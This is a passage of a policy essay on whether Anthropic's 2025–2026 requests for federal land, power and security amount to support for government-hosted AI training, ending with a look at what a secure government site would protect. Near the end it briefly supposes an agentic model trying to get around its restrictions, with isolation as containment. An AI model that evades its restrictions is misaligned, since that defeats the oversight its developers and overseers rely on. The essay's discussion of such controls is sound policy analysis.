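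Paducah follows an earlier partnership at the Portsmouth site in Ohio. Plans for the Savannah River site in South Carolina are less advanced. In July 2026 the government picked the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a phased lease there for a data centre with 2 GW of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department solicited proposals but accepted none. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now* that the department had shifted its attention to Ohio and Kentucky.

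These sites are all in the East, far from the BLM land that Anthropic wanted to use and outside the area Section 1222 covers. Although the Paducah site is on federal land, Kentucky's Public Service Commission still has to approve the agreement to supply the campus with electricity. The department announced its choice of developer about seven months after the date in Anthropic's calendar and expects to finish about three years after that date. The finished campus would be too small for a 5 GW training run.

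The Paducah announcement does not name an AI lab as a tenant or mention security conditions for whoever uses the data centre, though the department could still write some into the lease.

Anthropic has looked for computing power elsewhere. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. By June 2026 it had also signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres totalling over 1 GW, according to Tucson Post's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, which relayed a story from The Information. Anthropic had discussed financial support for the leases from Google, one of its investors. If the total was close to 1 GW, the average site would be under 100 MW, less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic forecast a single training run would need in 2028.

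### Objections to the plan

New data centres can raise household electricity bills. Utilities may spread the cost of new lines over all their customers, and rising demand can push up the price of power. Anthropic argued that federal approval of power lines would let officials charge developers for the lines, and that new power plants would hold prices down. It later pledged to absorb the rate increases that its own data centres cause. The pledge is useful, but it is voluntary and covers one company, and it is hard to work out how much of a price rise a single data centre causes.

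The Energy Department cites President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge at Paducah, where it says surplus power from the site will go to the regional grid and help reduce costs. The surplus may be small because the gas plants would have only 0.2 GW more capacity than the campus, and batteries only store electricity.

The complaint about local consent is harder to answer, because Anthropic considered avoiding state and local land-use permits the most important benefit of federal land. Zoning hearings are one of the main places where residents can object to a data centre's noise, water use or gas turbines. By July 2026 the administration was using federal land partly to "overcome growing local opposition", according to a news report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Anthropic proposed choosing sites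 where construction would do little harm to nearby communities. That would reduce the number of objectors but give the remaining ones no say. Some communities want the projects. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said the local and state officials he had spoken to strongly supported the one at Paducah.

Anthropic proposed keeping federal environmental review but speeding it up and waiving it for some parts of a project. It thought a general study of data centres might "partially or fully" meet the legal requirements for a particular site, but such a study cannot measure the air, groundwater or wildlife at a site that hasn't been chosen. Anthropic also proposed broader national security exemptions from the usual procedures, and a narrow exemption, passed by Congress, for AI data centres on federal land. It expected careful site selection to avoid wetlands, endangered species and historical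 remains. Officials would have to look for these before choosing a site, so they would still do part of the review, with less chance for the public to check it.

The plan would also give public help to some of the best-funded companies in the country. Besides providing land, Anthropic wanted the Energy Department to lend more to builders of power lines, from credit lines of $3.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It also wanted the department to let AI training sites go to the front of the queue for grid connections. Projects already in the queue, perhaps a factory or a wind farm, would wait longer. As safeguards, Anthropic proposed that developers would compete for the leases and that officials could make them pay for the new lines.

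The government could also make strong protection for model weights a condition of the lease, since a developer that wants the land has to accept the terms. Anthropic did not suggest this, although four months earlier it had asked the government to use its purchasing contracts in the same way.

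## Whether this is support for government-hosted training

Taken together, Anthropic's requests for intelligence, standards, power and land could look like a step towards government-hosted training, in which labs train their models or keep the weights at sites the government secures and runs. But a company can want some parts of that arrangement without the rest. Five questions separate the parts:

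1. Who owns the land?
2. Who guards the site?
3. Who holds the model weights?
4. Who operates the computers?
5. Who decides what to train?

The government can own a site that a private company runs. At Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the federal government owns the site and sets the work, while a private contractor employs the scientists and runs the laboratory from day to day. At Paducah, the government owns the land, and private companies will build and run the facilities there.

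Anthropic did not ask the government to train frontier models or take custody of their weights in the OSTP submission, in "Build AI in America" or in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026. It came closest when it asked for classified computers where officials could test finished models, since this may put a copy of the weights on a government system.

### Proposals that go further

Others have openly proposed a government project. In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. The government would set the goal and fund the work through long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Despite the name, the commission did not call for a secret government site, and it did not say who would hold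 the model weights.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went further in his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028 and argued that no startup could safely handle the technology alone. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure location, and the labs and cloud companies to take part through something like defence contracts or a joint venture.

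*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues for public ownership on the grounds that both companies promised to develop AI in humanity's interest and then gave in to market incentives. The proposal depends on investors rejecting the companies, and Anthropic completed its stock market listing in November 2026.

| Proposal | Land | Guards | Weights | Computers | What to train |
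|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security requests, 2025 | Company or its landlord | Company, with official warnings and standards | Company | Company or its cloud provider | Company |
| Anthropic's request for classified testing, 2025 | Government or a contractor | Government or a contractor | Government may hold a copy | Government or a contractor | Nothing; testing only |
| Anthropic's federal-land leases, 2025 | Government | Not specified | Not specified | Private companies | Private companies |
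| Anthropic's Framework, 2026 | Not specified | Company, as a legal duty | Company | Company | Company, but government can block release |
| US-China commission | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Companies under contract | Government sets the goal |
| Aschenbrenner | Secure site, owner not specified | Government | Government-led project | Companies and government together | Government |
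| Schneier on Security | Not specified | Nationalised company | Nationalised company | Nationalised company | Government, as owner |

For training, land is the only one of the five that Anthropic proposed to put in government hands, and even that was optional. In "Build AI in America", Anthropic wrote that developers could build on federal land "if they choose", as well as on private land. Its reason for proposing the option was speed. If Anthropic had wanted the government to guard its models, it would have had little reason to treat federal and private sites as interchangeable.

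### Wording that suggests a larger role

Some of Anthropic's language points towards more government control. Its OSTP submission called it "imperative that this technology be treated as a critical national asset". Anthropic tied the phrase to an action plan for competitiveness and security, though it would also suit an argument for public ownership. The US government already treats banks and power grids as critical, while private companies own and run most of them.

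The proposed study of agentic models is a better argument for the larger government role, because it was to cover "sufficient control over" those models as well as their security. Anthropic wanted the study conducted by the Energy Department, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. These two would be obvious candidates to run a secure government site for AI, and their study might well recommend creating such a site. But Anthropic did not specify whether the lab or the state should have control. It asked only about requirements that "may become appropriate", so the request allows for a government site without favouring one.

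In the same submission, Anthropic urged the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use all their existing powers to "accelerate AI research, development, and procurement". Read literally, this includes the government developing its own AI. But the request appears in a list of ways to get AI into federal offices faster, and most of that list concerns buying it.

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark used similarly loose wording about electricity when he told a House committee that "the U.S. government will need to build 50 gigawatts" of new generating capacity by 2027 (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He probably didn't mean that the government would build the power plants itself, since Anthropic's own plans called for private companies to build them.

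### The nuclear comparison

Amodei's comparison with nuclear materials is harder to dismiss as evidence of support for government-hosted training. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the most powerful systems might come to look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon. In that case, he wrote, they would threaten humanity as a whole, and "more aggressive regulatory measures" might be necessary. He did not name the measures, and he advised against getting ahead of the evidence.

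A footnote to the passage gives one example of what might change. Amodei wrote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be far worse. He did not mention sites or custody. The example could support tighter custody, since anyone who stole a model that posed these biological risks could remove its safeguards, but it could equally support strict limits on who may use the model, which do not require a government site.

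The history of American nuclear law also allows both readings. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissile material. Congress let private companies use it under licence from 1954 and own it from 1964. Today two privately owned plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, handle weapons-grade uranium under federal licences that require guards, fences and exact records of the material. Amodei's comparison could imply licensed companies with armed guards if he had the modern rules in mind, or government ownership if he meant those of 1946. The aviation rules he preferred for the present let private companies design and build aircraft.

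The essay's one other item relevant to hosting is Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies ensure it has enough "classified AI compute", which he listed with drones and cyberdefences under the heading of mutual defence. Classified computers could train military models or only run commercial ones on secret data, and he did not say which he meant.

### What Amodei and Clark have said about a takeover

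In June 2026 Emily Chang interviewed Amodei for Bloomberg and asked why the government would not take over a company with technology this powerful. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, Amodei replied that governments had built or helped build almost every earlier technology of this importance. He said AI was the first to come mainly from the private sector, which he would not have chosen. He still did not think the government should take over Anthropic completely, and said it scared him for either companies or the government to have the technology.

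This is the statement most favourable to a government project, because Amodei conceded that private development was not his ideal. But he was describing how AI had come about, and he made no proposal based on it. Elsewhere in the interview, published as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said, "We exist within a free enterprise system, and there's nothing wrong with this."

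He offered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an alternative to a takeover. The Trust is an independent body that can appoint and remove a majority of the company's board and, through the board, dismiss him. It does limit his power, but Anthropic designed it, the public has no vote in it, and it would not protect the company against spying.

In March 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private firms should be free to build AI for profit when American law does not let them build nuclear weapons (Thompson 2026, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*). He reminded Clark that Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at the same time, and that society has to decide which products may leave it. He said Anthropic had worked for years with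 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, to test its models on nuclear technology and keep dangerous knowledge out of public hands. He said nuclear weapons themselves "absolutely should only be the domain of government".

Clark's answer explains why a government monopoly on AI would be excessive, since most of what a model does has nothing to do with weapons. It is less convincing on theft. A company can check what its model produces, but a thief who has the weights can use the model for anything it is capable of. On Clark's own account, the dangerous part would then be outside anyone's control, which is the strongest reason to ask for more protection than a company can provide.

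Both answers were about whether AI should be in private hands at all, so neither rules out a narrower arrangement in which Anthropic stays independent but trains a particular model at a secure government site under contract.

### Amodei's distrust of the state

The strongest evidence against reading the proposals as support for a government project is in the same June essay as the nuclear comparison. Amodei devoted a section to the danger that a government could use powerful AI to take or entrench power. A fully automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that soldiers may refuse. An AI system could also work out intimate details of every citizen's life from data already on sale.

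His remedies would all limit the government's use of AI. He wanted courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and he wanted to ban their use inside the United States. He wanted to stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. He also proposed that anyone facing government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

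The last proposal works only if somebody outside the government can offer models as strong as the government's, so it would be very hard to combine with a government monopoly on the best models. If the strongest model existed only at a secret federal site, a citizen's lawyer could not use it or even know how good it was.

Amodei applied the same suspicion to his own industry, writing that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that the essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. That explains why he asked for a regulator with power to block a model but also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had urged governments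 and companies to "intervene as surgically as possible", and a national project would be far from surgical.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view, since nationalisation would take control of a very valuable business away from its owners. But Amodei also asked for binding limits on the company, and his worry about state power was soon tested in practice.

### The conflicts of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) because the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In an interview on 28 February, Amodei defended these two "red lines" and called on Congress to write its own rules (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). By then the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep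 a supplier's products out of military systems.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, also warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Seven months earlier, the company had suggested using the same Act to get grid connections for AI training sites.

The dispute was over two uses of Anthropic's model, not where the computers were. Anthropic was willing to have the government run its models on secret networks. Clark had told Congress in 2025 that Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work, was in use across all 18 US intelligence agencies, and he recommended installing AI applications on classified workstations. Anthropic could object to the two uses because it still controlled the model and the terms of the contract. At a site where officials held the weights and could retrain them, they might have had little need for the company's consent.

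The government does not need to own, guard or operate a site to take an AI model off the market. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July, more than two weeks later. TweakTown reported that the order followed a call to the White House from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, about vulnerabilities in the models.

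That same month Anthropic was asking Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models. Unlike the June order, the proposed power would be limited to four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), with independent evaluations and safeguards against misuse. The order shows why a company might want those limits in law before giving officials more control. To supporters of a government project, it shows instead that the state will step in anyway and might do so more competently with its own experts and computers.

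Amodei drew a milder conclusion from the year's disputes. He told the Economist, in an interview reposted as *An interview with Dario Amodei*, that some good might come of the crisis because it had made "the balance of power of this technology" an urgent subject.

### Evaluators inside the company

By autumn Anthropic had chosen a different way for outsiders to watch its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In the first step of his plan, labs would host embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-level access. In the other two, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its chip controls.

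Anthropic then gave this kind of access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The METR staff can look at the company's work, but they don't hold the weights or choose what to train, and unlike bank examiners they don't work for the government.

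The difference between a government site and an embedded evaluator affects how to read the earlier request for "sufficient control". Officials would run the work at a government site, whereas an embedded evaluator leaves the company in charge but makes its conduct harder to hide. The evaluator depends on the company's cooperation and can't stop a dangerous training run alone. A government operator could stop one, but there might be nobody independent watching the operator.

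Amodei's essay of November 2026 continued in the same direction. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first. The US-China commission had recommended a race because of the same fear, but Amodei now wanted legislation to slow the leading companies down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted a later passage in which Amodei wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey the new law. That rule fits companies that make their own decisions, because if officials decided what to train and how to guard it, much of the fault could lie with the officials.

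Anthropic also disclosed in the essay that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

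The delay suggests that Anthropic still regards guarding the weights as its own job. But it also means that twenty months after asking for government help, a leading lab did not think its defences were ready for its next model. Someone who favours a government site could cite that as evidence that companies cannot protect their weights alone.

### What a government site would protect

A well-run government site would help most with preventing the theft of model weights. The government could keep the training computers off outside networks, post armed guards, search staff on the way out and check them for foreign ties. These measures would make it harder for hackers to steal the weights and for an insider to carry out a copy. Isolation would also help contain an agentic model that tried to get around its restrictions. Anthropic could adopt many of these measures itself, but it has found isolation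 difficult, and it cannot investigate its employees with the powers of an intelligence agency.

Securing the training site would protect the model's weights only while they stayed there. Once the model was on sale, a thief could target the least secure of the data centres that serve customers. The government could guard all of those data centres, at enormous expense, or keep the model off the market. Protecting only the training site would still make sense for a model that the lab had not released, especially one it was using to build the next model.

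Algorithmic secrets would be safer than they are now, but they could still leak. Background checks and rules against sharing work between teams would reduce the number of people who could reveal a method, but would also make it harder for researchers to learn from each other. The standard example of a leak despite such rules is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared to work at Los Alamos during the Second World War, who passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He could carry much of what he knew in his head. Researchers who could not get a clearance might also stay at private labs, along with the secrets they know.

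Government custody has its own risks. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and criminals and foreign states later used some of them. A single national site holding several labs' models would also be a more valuable target than any one lab. If every lab had to use it, one traitor or mistake could expose all of their models.

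Training models at a government site would leave distillation almost unchanged, because distillation works through a lab's public products. Amodei has treated it as a separate problem. In July, according to TNW (2026), he listed ending industrial-scale distillation alongside mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. Stopping it would take better checks on customers, cooperation between labs and action against resellers. A government site could prevent distillation only if the public had no access to the model, and the lab would then lose the sales that pay for training the next one.
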